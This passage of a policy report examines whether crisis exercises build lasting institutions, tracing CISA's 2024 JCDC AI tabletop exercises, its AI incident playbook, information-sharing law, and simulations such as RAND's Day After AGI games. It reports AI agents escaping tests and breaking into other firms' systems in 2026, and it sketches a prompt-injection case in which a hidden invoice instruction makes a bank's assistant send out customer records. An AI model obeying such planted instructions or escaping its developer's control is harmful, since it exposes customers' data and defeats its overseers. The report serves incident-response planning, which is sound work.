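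The NRC recognised this problem and, about three decades after the first rule, issued *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011). It required operators to vary their scenarios over an eight-year cycle and to include an attack on the plant, an accident that escalates quickly, and one with little or no radioactive release. This makes scenarios less predictable, but operators still write them, and it is hard to know how much of a good score comes from rehearsal.

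Oil companies have even more control over the result. Hunt and Pond write that when a company records a PREP exercise, it certifies that, in its own judgement, its spill management team meets its needs. The programme's designers also wanted it to be economically feasible for government and industry, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Release of 2016 National Preparedness for Response Exercise Program (NPREP) Guidelines* (2016). That is sensible, because a programme that bankrupted small terminals would not last, but it limits how hard the exercises can be.

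BP's spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which federal regulators had approved, listed walruses among the animals to protect, although none live there. When Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, companies had been holding PREP exercises for about 16 years, and the error was still in the plan. The plan is close to what Lee Clarke meant by a fantasy document, and it shows that a legal duty can keep exercises going without ensuring that they expose flaws in the plans.

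Compulsory programmes can also be slow to change. In 2019 the NRC and FEMA published the first full revision of their joint criteria since 1980, although they had issued supplements in between. Reactors change slowly enough for this to be acceptable, but an AI exercise based on criteria even five years old would test a kind of system that developers had stopped using. A law on AI exercises would therefore do better to set how often they happen and who pays, and leave the scenarios to an agency that can rewrite them every year.

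The NRC has taken a middle course for the two years between full exercises. Its *Production and Utilization Facilities; Emergency Planning and Preparedness Exercise Requirements* (1996) gave operators more freedom over their training in that period, so staff can try something difficult and fail without receiving a federal grade.

### What exercises add once a body exists

An exercise can reveal problems in a new body that are not visible on paper. The NCCIC had been open for about 11 months when Cyber Storm III tested it. Organisations sent it reports in different formats, which made them hard to combine. Some players assumed that the NCCIC's situation reports covered everything known and stopped looking for information elsewhere, which might have caused harm in a real attack.

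Exercises also help a body maintain its relationships. After Cyber Storm II, many participants told GAO that the exercise had been valuable because it led them to update their contact lists and improve their response. This is a modest benefit for an exercise that cost $6.4 million, and a cheaper one could probably have prompted the same updates to contact lists. But it takes an exercise on that scale to test how hundreds of organisations behave when they all call the same centre at once.

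Exercises therefore have a clearer record of repairing institutions than of founding them. In the hypothetical case, an agency that already had a duty desk could use a tabletop exercise to find out whether developers would call it. The agency would also have someone whose job was to fix any problems the exercise exposed.

### Proposals that wait for a disaster

Exercises might still help to found institutions after a delay. The political scientist John Kingdon described the general pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Specialists work on proposals for years, and then a crisis gives them a short period in which politicians will adopt one. An exercise could produce such a proposal, even if politicians would adopt it only after a disaster.

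Both disasters that led to compulsory exercises fit the first part of this pattern. In December 1978, three months before the Three Mile Island accident, a joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed emergency planning zones of about 10 and 50 miles around nuclear plants. The NRC added the zones to its rules after the accident, and its rules still include them. Before the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress had argued over oil spill bills for about 15 years without passing a comprehensive law. But the nuclear zones came from a technical study and the oil bills from ordinary lawmaking, so neither is a delayed effect of an exercise.

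There is less evidence that exercises create lasting institutions. One possible example is the cyber plan, whose final 2016 version kept ideas tested in Cyber Storm III in 2010. Another is the influenza bill drafted during the work that followed Cygnus, which officials used as a starting point for the Coronavirus Act. In both cases the exercise improved or prompted a document, and a later decision by someone else gave it force. CERT is a counterexample, because Scherlis and Squires proposed it after the worm and had a team within days.

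A proposal can also go out of date before a disaster occurs. Suppose relevant disasters happen at random, on average once every ten years. The chance that one happens while a draft is still usable is about 39% if the draft stays usable for five years and about 78% if it stays usable for 15. AI proposals will probably go out of date quickly, although serious AI incidents may also be more frequent than reactor accidents.

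An after-action report is more likely to have this delayed effect if it contains a proposal specific enough for a minister to adopt quickly. A page setting out a duty desk's powers, staffing and annual cost could go into a bill within a week of a disaster, whereas a recommendation to "improve coordination" is too vague for a legislature to vote on. Researchers could later use the page's wording to trace the institution back to the exercise.

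## The 2024 JCDC exercises on AI incidents and what became of them

JCDC, CISA's partnership with industry, ran two AI exercises in 2024, long enough ago for outsiders to check what remains of them. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. Six months later JCDC lost most of the contractors it relied on. By the summer of 2026 AI developers' own agents were breaking into other companies' systems, so companies had reason to use whatever the exercises had left behind.

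### The exercises in Reston and San Francisco

DHS launched JCDC in 2021. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Teams Up with Companies to Defend Critical Infrastructure* noted that the launch followed several widely reported ransomware attacks, including those on Colonial Pipeline and JBS. By 2024 JCDC also had an AI planning group, JCDC.AI, which was trying to build a community of AI providers, security vendors and operators of critical infrastructure. The AI exercises therefore had the advantage of starting with an existing host organisation and membership, as Sheltered Harbor had.

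The first exercise took place on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston. Fifteen companies took part, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*. CISA named 13 of them, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and smaller firms that specialise in securing AI. The FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice also sent people, and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

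CISA did not name Anthropic, Google or Meta among the companies that attended, although it said other technology firms were also there. It did not name any bank, hospital or utility either. Most participants built AI, secured it or investigated attacks on it, and few could have spoken for an organisation that merely depended on it.

CISA kept the scenario secret at the time and later posted it on its website. It had three modules, according to CyberScoop, and simulated a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. According to the objectives on CISA's page for the series, participants were to face a multistage incident, explore what information they could share, examine how companies would respond, find weaknesses in industry and government plans, and work out what each side needed from the other.

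Several companies were new to JCDC, and Clayton Romans, its associate director, told CyberScoop that the organisers wanted to establish a common vocabulary with them. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, he also said the exercise had helped CISA learn whom to contact at the companies when an AI incident happens, and helped the companies learn whom to contact in government. This is the clearest evidence that the exercise produced working contacts, but it comes from an organiser speaking within days of the event.

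JCDC held the second exercise in September 2024 at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco. The scenario was an AI cybersecurity incident in financial services. Participants included critical infrastructure companies that were building AI into their operations, which partly filled a gap in attendance at the Reston exercise. CISA says the two exercises drew about 150 specialists in total, which suggests that roughly 100 attended the second.

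The participants in San Francisco also tested a draft of the playbook, about three months after JCDC's first discussion. British officials, by contrast, took years over the lessons of Exercise Cygnus and left most of them unfinished. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the British officials, since writing a playbook is much easier than expanding social care.

### A playbook that CISA had already planned

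CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025. In the text, CISA described it as "a direct result" of the two exercises, which is too strong, because the decision to write it came before the participants met in Reston. CISA had already announced the playbook in its press release on the first exercise and promised to publish it by the end of 2024.

The exercises probably influenced the playbook's contents. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said that the specialists' insights had shaped it, but it is hard to tell which ideas came from the exercises. On the day of the first one, Romans told CyberScoop that an AI incident could endanger either an AI system or another system that an AI had created. The playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident includes the same two possibilities. Participants may have refined the definition, but JCDC evidently had the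 outline of it by then.

CISA does not appear to have published an after-action report or the draft that participants tested. Comparing that draft with the final text would show what the second exercise changed.

The exercises may also have helped by giving the writers a deadline. A draft had to be ready by September because about 100 people were coming to San Francisco to test it. The final playbook came out two weeks later than promised and six days before a change of president. If it had slipped another month, new leaders with other priorities would have had to decide whether to publish it. It was still finished quickly compared with the national cyber response plan tested in Cyber Storm III, which took more than six years to reach its final form.

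### What a company shares and what CISA does with it

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to process invoices. An attacker hides an instruction in one invoice, and the assistant obeys it by sending customer records to an outside address. Going by CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the bank and the agency would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The bank's security team emails JCDC. It can use CISA's web form instead, which has an encrypted channel, but JCDC's partners should then send an email to say they have done so.
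2. The team works through a checklist and fills in what it can. It states how confident it is and whether it has confirmed that the activity was malicious, because CISA would rather have partial information early than a complete account late.
3. The bank can label its report under the Traffic Light Protocol to limit who may see it.
4. CISA's analysts check the report, compare it with other information and remove identifying details.
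5. CISA decides what to do. It may warn other victims, publish technical advice, share ways of detecting the attack or work with partners to disrupt the attacker's infrastructure.

The checklist has nine headings, and a security team would recognise most of its questions from other cyberattacks. They cover how the attacker got in, which internet addresses were involved, what information was lost and what the company has done in response.

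The questions specific to AI are the most useful. CISA asks for the model's name, version and source, what the company knows about its training data, and whether the model runs on a platform for AI agents. It also asks which outside systems the model may have been able to reach directly. In the bank's case, the answer could reveal a second victim that hasn't yet noticed a problem. CISA also requests the hostile prompt and the model's response, which would let other companies test whether their own assistants can be fooled in the same way.

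CISA states that the playbook imposes no requirements and doesn't change existing legal duties. The fact sheet doesn't commit CISA to reply within any set time, and it gives companies email addresses and web links but no telephone number. CISA does have a general telephone line that a company could call at night, but the company would have to find the number elsewhere.

The playbook's scope is a more serious limitation. CISA excludes "AI safety topics", including risks to life, health, property and the environment, and tells organisations to handle those under their own procedures. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and disrupts a hospital's booking system would create both a cybersecurity problem and a safety problem. The hospital could use the playbook to report the intrusion. The agent's developer would find it harder to use, because the checklist of the attacker's identity, techniques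 and level of access is written as though the attacker were a third party, not the developer's own agent.

### JCDC after the playbook

CISA called the playbook a "living document" that would be "regularly updated", but it did not appear to have published a revised version by November 2026, 22 months later. The slides that Raunak and Cihon prepared for NIST in May 2026 still used the playbook's definition. When CISA returned to the subject that October, it worked with NIST and the NSA to issue practices for control incidents that were separate from the playbook.

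CISA set no date for the promised updates and named no official responsible for them, so they were easy to neglect. It asked partners to build the playbook into their own procedures and to email suggestions. Some companies may have adopted parts of the playbook, which would then survive in internal documents that outsiders can't see. But updating the playbook itself required JCDC staff to read the suggestions and rewrite the text, and JCDC soon had far fewer people to do it.

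JCDC had only a small federal staff and relied on contractors for its daily work, including writing memos and arranging meetings. Its contract with the technology firm ICF expired on 25 July 2025 after DHS failed to renew it in time. One anonymous source told Cybersecurity Dive that JCDC "went from 100-plus ICF contractors to 10", and another confirmed that more than 100 had gone. In its published statement, CISA did not dispute the figures but said it was reviewing contracts and trying to avoid any effect on its operations.

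The contract seems to have lapsed while waiting for approval. The secretary of homeland security, Kristi Noem, required her office to approve almost every contract in the department, and a request to extend this one by a year was waiting there, reportedly among more than a thousand others. The programme lost the people who organised its meetings, which did not require a senior official to decide that AI exercises were a bad idea.

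During the government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025, only about a third of CISA's employees remained at work, according to Stanford CIS (2025). DHS then announced layoffs at the agency, and Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) reported that they affected staff in the division that manages relations with outside organisations. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the shutdown had already forced that division to stop all communication with its foreign partners, although JCDC was likely to continue some international work.

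JCDC itself survived. In May 2026 CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, named it as one of the existing partnerships through which he wanted to work more closely with industry, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*. His remark shows that the partnership still had official backing, but not how many people worked there or whether DHS had replaced the contractors.

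The status of JCDC.AI is harder to establish. In September 2025, CISA's page on the exercises listed an email address for the group, but CISA had evidently stopped maintaining the page. Eight months after the playbook was published, the page still used its old title and said the agency "will incorporate" the lessons into it. There is no clear public evidence that the group has met since.

CISA has not publicly announced a third exercise in the series either. It publicised the first the day after it took place, with quotations from ten company executives, so a third on the same scale would probably have attracted attention under the old leadership. The new leadership may prefer less publicity. When DHS announced the layoffs, it complained that CISA had previously concentrated on "censorship, branding and electioneering". CISA could therefore have held a third exercise privately.

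Other parts of the government continued to hold AI exercises. On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior executives to the Pentagon for an AI tabletop exercise, from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It was the second in the Army's series, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). But it was meant to speed up the Army's use of AI agents for cyber defence, so it did not replace exercises on how companies and civilian agencies respond to AI incidents.

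CISA's October 2026 strategy includes plans to modernise exercises and to begin reviewing the agency's core services within 60 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. After that review, CISA could restore JCDC's support staff or move JCDC's work to another partnership.

### The law that protects companies when they share

A company that reports an attack gives the government evidence of the company's weaknesses, and its lawyers will want to know whether a regulator, customer or competitor could use the report against it. To address this concern, the playbook relies mainly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act and the agency share the initials CISA, but "CISA 2015" in legal writing means the act.

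Under the act, companies don't give up legal privilege or trade secret protection by sharing information. The public cannot obtain that information through freedom of information requests, and regulators cannot use it in enforcement. Companies can also share threat information with each other without breaching antitrust law, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The antitrust protection is particularly relevant to AI developers, which compete fiercely and might otherwise hesitate to discuss security problems together.

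The act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which are broadly the technical details of a threat and the means of stopping it. The invoice containing the hidden instruction would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the act would protect a developer's notes on how it trained the model, or a record of the model's reasoning before it broke a rule. Investigators may need that material to understand a control incident.

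The act's liability protection also depends on how a company shares threat information. It applies to information that arrives through a process DHS must run. A developer that instead telephones an official it met in Reston may therefore have less protection. Personal contacts can persuade a company to report, but its lawyers may still insist that it use the official channel.

Congress wrote the act to last ten years and then failed to agree on a long-term renewal before the first term ended.

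| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during the government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

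The February renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). That helps a company sued over something it shared in October 2025, but its lawyers had to give advice that month without knowing what Congress would do.

The first lapse lasted six weeks, but it seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies were used to sharing after ten years and could reasonably expect a renewal. The evidence is weak, though, because if a nervous lawyer blocked a report, there would be no public trace of it. AI developers that had only recently joined JCDC would also have been less used to sharing.

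The latest extension passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee and wants changes to protect free speech, has been the obstacle to a longer one. Business groups have warned that another lapse would also endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, because it relies on the act's protections.

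The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act to 2035 and add a definition of AI to it. In November 2026 a coalition of 35 business associations urged Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version of the bill. A definition might help close the first gap if Congress also stated which AI information the act protects, but on its own it would do little to protect a developer's training records.

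### Meeting in private

The 2015 Act protects the information a company shares. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave companies and agencies a legal framework for meeting in private. American law generally requires meetings to be open to the public when federal officials seek advice from a group of companies, and few companies would describe a weakness they had not yet fixed at an open meeting.

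Edwards (2026) reported in July, in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, that DHS has replaced CIPAC with a framework called ANCHOR-CI. It has councils for individual sectors, cross-sector problems, regions, and industries outside the traditional sectors. AI developers could plausibly form a council of the last type, though Edwards mentions no plan for one.

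ANCHOR-CI relies on section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which allows the secretary to exempt an advisory body from the rules on open meetings. Edwards does not report whether the secretary has done so. The new framework has an initial term of only two years. Unless the secretary extends that term, the framework will expire in 2028, perhaps before a new council for AI has had time to become useful.

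A bank can email CISA about a hacked AI assistant without CIPAC or its replacement. The framework matters more for the regular conversations in which companies and officials compare weaknesses and agree on what to do next time. A group like JCDC.AI would need those conversations to keep a playbook current.

### No public record of use in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had taken part in the Reston exercise two years earlier. There is no public evidence that either company used the playbook in its response, or that anyone called a contact they had made through JCDC. The same is true of the other AI incidents companies disclosed that summer.

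Companies may still have used them. They report voluntarily, CISA removes their names before passing information on, and the 2015 Act exempts the reports from freedom of information requests. The act was in force throughout that summer, so a company could have made a protected report without the public learning of it. This secrecy encourages companies to report, but it also makes it very difficult to find out whether the playbook works.

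CISA has kept its web form, the main reporting channel, in use, and in November 2026 it revised the questions so that analysts could more easily link attacks on different organisations. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) reports that anyone can submit the form without signing in and that CISA expects it to take about 30 minutes. But the form covers every kind of cyber incident, so the AI exercises had little to do with its survival.

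According to Help Net Security, the revised form distinguishes between malware, deception, hacking and insider threats. A company attacked by an AI agent could reasonably choose hacking. The choice would be harder for a developer whose own agent had escaped. The agent was inside the developer's network but was not an employee, and it may have hacked somebody without any human intending it. If two developers classified similar events differently, CISA could miss the connection between the events.

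CISA could learn more about the playbook's use without identifying anyone. It could publish an annual count of reports that followed the AI checklist, or ask companies after an incident whether they had heard of the playbook. A count of zero would be embarrassing, but it would help the agency decide whether to revise the playbook or withdraw it.

### What the exercises left behind

| Outcome | Evidence by November 2026 | Judgement |
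|---|---|---|
| Individual skills | Participants praised the exercises in 2024, but nobody appears to have tested them since | Probable at first, and probably much weaker now |
| Working contacts | Romans said each side had learned whom to contact; JCDC then lost most of its contractors | Created, but badly damaged |
| Documents | The playbook exists, with no revision found | Survived, but is ageing |
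| Repeating programme | Two exercises in 2024 and no third announced | Not established |
| Standing body | JCDC predates the exercises; no public sign that JCDC.AI still meets | None created |

The contacts are the hardest to judge because nobody has published a list. At the 20% annual turnover assumed earlier, about 41% of the pairs formed in Reston would have lasted two years. If the cuts at CISA also removed half of the government contacts, the share would fall to about 20%. The true figure depends on whether companies mainly met federal employees, some of whom stayed, or contractors, most of whom left.

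The playbook is a better result than many tabletop exercises produce. Its checklist includes questions about AI systems that ordinary incident forms lack, and companies can still copy it into their own procedures. But the playbook is not a durable institution, because no organisation has a duty to maintain it or to act on any reports companies submit under it. Many of its questions will stay useful for years, but they assume that somebody is attacking the AI, and that assumption had already become too narrow by the summer of 2026.

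CISA might have kept the playbook current at little expense by naming an official to revise it each January and by telephoning every company on the contact list twice a year. Those steps would have given new staff specific tasks to take over. They would not have kept JCDC's contractors, who left because the secretary's office had not approved a request for more money. JCDC's AI exercises were not funded by members' fees, as Sheltered Harbor was, or required by law, as the nuclear exercises are, so their future depended on a budget that the participants did not control.

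## Other AI crisis simulations and who takes part in them

The JCDC exercises included both government agencies and AI companies, but many later simulations have involved only one side. Officials have rehearsed responding to a dangerous model without its developer, and company executives have planned for a hostile government with no officials taking part. This limits the lasting institutions these exercises can create, because a company and an agency must both agree to set up a reporting channel between them.

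### Exercises with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran three tabletop exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues published the findings in July 2026 in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

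In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. But the government had some power over the company. In the second turn, an equally capable competing model appeared with few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download it and run it on their own computers, so the ministers could no longer deal with the problem by pressuring one company.

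The officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem, because they had no agreed threshold. They did not know how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They could not independently test the model and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help. The officials also had to weigh whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

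They wanted governments to prepare several standing arrangements in advance:

- thresholds for declaring a national crisis
- regular reviews of cyber defences
- a technical capacity to evaluate AI models independently
- plans for giving specific advice to the organisations most at risk
- international frameworks that governments can activate quickly
- a structured flow of information from developers to government

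Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get that information. For example, a ministry buying access to a model could require the developer to report serious misuse within a day. The clause would bind the company until the contract ended, even if everyone who had attended the exercise left their jobs.

The finding about information needs some caution, because FlowGPT's developer was fictional and RAND describes the players only as government officials. The scenario therefore determined how much the company would share. A real developer might have shared more, or explained that it did not keep the records the ministers wanted. The lack of agreed thresholds is a more convincing finding, because senior officials are likely to know whether their own government has any.

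During the exercise, the senior officials also discussed using the crisis to bring about institutional change, since it would attract the money and political will to make lasting preparations and build the institutions they lacked. Nuclear and oil regulation developed this way.

The exercises produced a public report. There is no clear public sign that they have led any of the three governments to adopt a threshold or open a channel, although the report is only a few months old. The organisers cannot make those changes themselves, because a research institute has no power to decide, for example, when Germany is in a national crisis.

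### RAND's Day After AGI games

RAND, an American research organisation, has used the same basic method much more often in its Day After AGI series. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition. By autumn 2025 RAND had run 52 games with nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, a member of the team. The games totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players in each two-hour game. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the "hundreds".

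*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of the games in detail. The players, who needed no preparation, acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots and utilities across the United States, and 26 people were dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories.

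The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The government could hardly do both, so the players asked for a quicker way to trace an attack to its source. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

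Players also had trouble with the practical steps. They wanted to switch off infected machines without shutting down everything else, but did not know which systems the government could shut down. Any shutdown would also need the cooperation of the companies that built and ran the machines. Some players suggested a rapid partnership with AI labs, because much of the talent needed to analyse a rogue model works there. Players in all four games wanted international cooperation and thought it would help to set up a back channel to China beforehand.

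The four games had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former US officials. All 11 players in the fourth game came from government, whereas nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts. RAND wanted people with different backgrounds because nobody knows what an AGI crisis would involve. Mixing backgrounds is a sensible way to collect ideas, but neither an analyst playing the defence secretary nor a former official can commit the Pentagon to anything.

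Players in other scenarios also wanted government and AI companies to work more closely together. In six games described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), an American company said it had reached AGI and asked for government support, and the players wanted a framework for working with such companies. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, based on seven games about Chinese efforts to exploit public anger over AI, recommends partnerships with developers before a crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommends playbooks for dealing with dominant AI firms.

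Recurring recommendations in the Quantum Dawn exercises were a sign that financial firms had not finished the work. Recurring recommendations in RAND's games are weaker evidence of neglect, because many players may not have known what earlier groups had recommended. The games also share a design and a host, so they do not independently confirm one another.

Some results were specific to a scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, on a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions on a Chinese AI system for cyber operations. Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging the system, although they did not know for certain who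 was behind the attacks. It would help a government to know about that tendency before a real crisis, but the finding is hard to turn into a corrective action with an owner and a deadline.

There is no public sign that the US government has followed up on the games. RAND started the series itself and pays for it from its own income and gifts, so no department commissioned the findings or has to respond to them. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks that players wanted, but don't assign any to a particular agency. Their next step is to run more games, some of which would give players the missing capabilities to see which ones help. Serving officials may have taken ideas back to their agencies, but outsiders would struggle to trace them.

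The Robot Insurgency series is a repeating programme, but it does little to maintain contacts between organisations. Each of its four games had different players, who might never need to work together.

RAND's series resembles Intelligence Rising, an older game about possible AI futures. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 Intelligence Rising games over four years. They concluded that races to develop AI were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial. They also thought the game had helped participants understand how complicated AI governance is. A game can teach players such things for years without any organisation changing its procedures.

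### Exercises with a government host

Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted the US Army's first AI tabletop exercise in September 2025, with about 15 chief executives. The Army says the exercise launched Project ARIA, a programme to supply AI to units in the field, automate planning and budgeting, and use AI to manage supply chains.

In the second exercise, a half-day session at the Pentagon in April 2026, an imaginary adversary in the Indo-Pacific was using AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The executives had to identify existing tools that could help, and the group examined policies that might obstruct their use. The head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 items to consider or improve, none of which was a specific product. The Army planned to start trying promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

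The Army had the authority to act on the results, and the executives had a reason to help because the Army might buy their products. An exercise on AI control incidents would require much more from executives, who would have to describe how their own agents might escape and perhaps accept a duty to report escapes, without the prospect of a sale.

It is also unclear whether the first exercise gave the Army the idea for Project ARIA. The Army may have already planned the programme and used the meeting to launch it, just as CISA had decided to write its playbook before the Reston meeting. Either way, Project ARIA is a programme for adopting AI, so it would not help a company whose systems an AI agent had entered.

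Canada's government co-hosted an exercise more closely related to AI incidents. In spring 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on AI and national security with the think tank CIGI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start assessing and addressing the most challenging scenarios immediately. It calls its findings preliminary and invites suggestions for improvement. The Privy Council Office has a better chance of acting on the findings than a research institute would, but the public result so far is a report, as it was in Europe.

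The European Union already has the means to run much larger joint exercises. More than 5,000 people from national agencies, EU bodies and industry took part in Cyber Europe on 10 and 11 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. They responded to simulated attacks that halted cargo in ports and stopped trains between countries. This exercise was about transport, but the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, which led it, could include an escaped AI agent in a future scenario without having to find a host or recruit participants from scratch.

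### What AI companies plan in private

Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 9 October) that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe involving AI. The executives think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The attack could come from agents that escape an internal test or from a criminal using an already available model.

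The planning includes looking for worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut AI down. They expect a shutdown to be difficult, partly because the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and people can already download many open-weight models. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

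OpenAI said its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, which they do not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Companies may also rehearse the technical response, separately from the political planning that Curi describes. But nothing in her account suggests that agencies, regulators or possible victims take part, and it is unclear whether the companies plan together or alone.

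This planning could still affect which institutions exist later. The executives know that Congress will not pass regulation now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. This resembles the pattern John Kingdon described, in which specialists prepare proposals and wait for a crisis to make them politically possible. A company with a draft bill ready could have more influence than a research institute with a list of missing capabilities. But the bill would reflect the company's interests, and the people who had to rely on the new arrangements would not have helped rehearse them.

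### Who could commit an organisation to act

Participants can turn a finding into a commitment only if they control the staff or money required, or can persuade someone who does. The exercises differ greatly in how much of this control or influence their participants have.

| Exercise | Who took part | Who could commit an organisation | What publicly remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Senior officials playing ministers | Officials, within their real powers; nobody for a developer | A report |
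| Day After AGI | Mainly officials, former officials and analysts, with business and civil-society leaders in some games | Some serving officials, within their real powers | Reports and a repeating series |
| Canadian exercise | Hosts were the Privy Council Office and CIGI | Possibly the Privy Council Office, for its own work | A report |
| US Army exercises | Army leaders and company executives | Both sides, on adopting AI tools | One repeat and Project ARIA |
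| AI companies' planning | Company executives | Executives, for their own companies | Nothing published |

None of these exercises appears to have produced a public protocol for handling an AI incident or a standing body to respond to one. The Army's exercises had senior people on both sides and the clearest result, but one case isn't enough to show that their seniority was the reason, and the prospect of sales may have mattered more.

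Role-play makes participants seem to have more authority than they do. An official who plays a minister can decide during the game to restrict a model or share intelligence with another country, but the decision binds nobody afterwards because the official's real job doesn't carry those powers. To get a real commitment, the organisers would have to ask participants at the end what they could do in their actual jobs.

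If only senior people are invited, probably nobody in the exercise will know how to stop a particular training run. Engineers know how, but they need someone like a chief executive to approve the budget for a night team. In the invented tabletop exercise from earlier, the best arrangement might be for engineers and duty officers to work through the scenario, with executives and the agency's head of operations joining for the last half hour to accept or reject each corrective action.

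Companies can prepare for some incidents without government involvement. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) use a literature review, interviews and five tabletop exercises to examine what businesses and civil society can do. They argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of advanced AI in time, because private firms do much of the leading research and policy moves too slowly.

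The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 also leave much to developers. They include drills among the preparations for control incidents, according to the National Law Review, but following the practices is voluntary. A developer's own drill could show whether its staff can stop an agent outside working hours, but not whether a government agency would answer a call, unless that agency took part.

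### Whether regulators should be in the room

A company may find it harder to ignore a conclusion it reached in front of its regulator, but it may also be less willing to admit the weakness that led to that conclusion. For example, a developer might discover during an exercise that nobody on its night shift has permission to stop a training run. It might admit this immediately to its own staff, but if a regulator were present, its lawyer might prefer to say that the company is reviewing its procedures.

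The European exercises suggest that regulators, or at least officials with the power to demand information, should take part. The players had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, and its risk assessment could have been biased. Players in RAND's economic games had a similar concern, and RAND recommends that governments build the capacity to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on companies' reports. An exercise that includes both developers and regulators could at least establish which records a developer keeps and which ones a regulator would need.

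Regulators can also clear up misunderstandings about the rules, such as the one about reporting attacks that emerged during Waking Shark II, the British banking exercise. In the American nuclear industry, regulators' inspections give operators a reason to admit mistakes.

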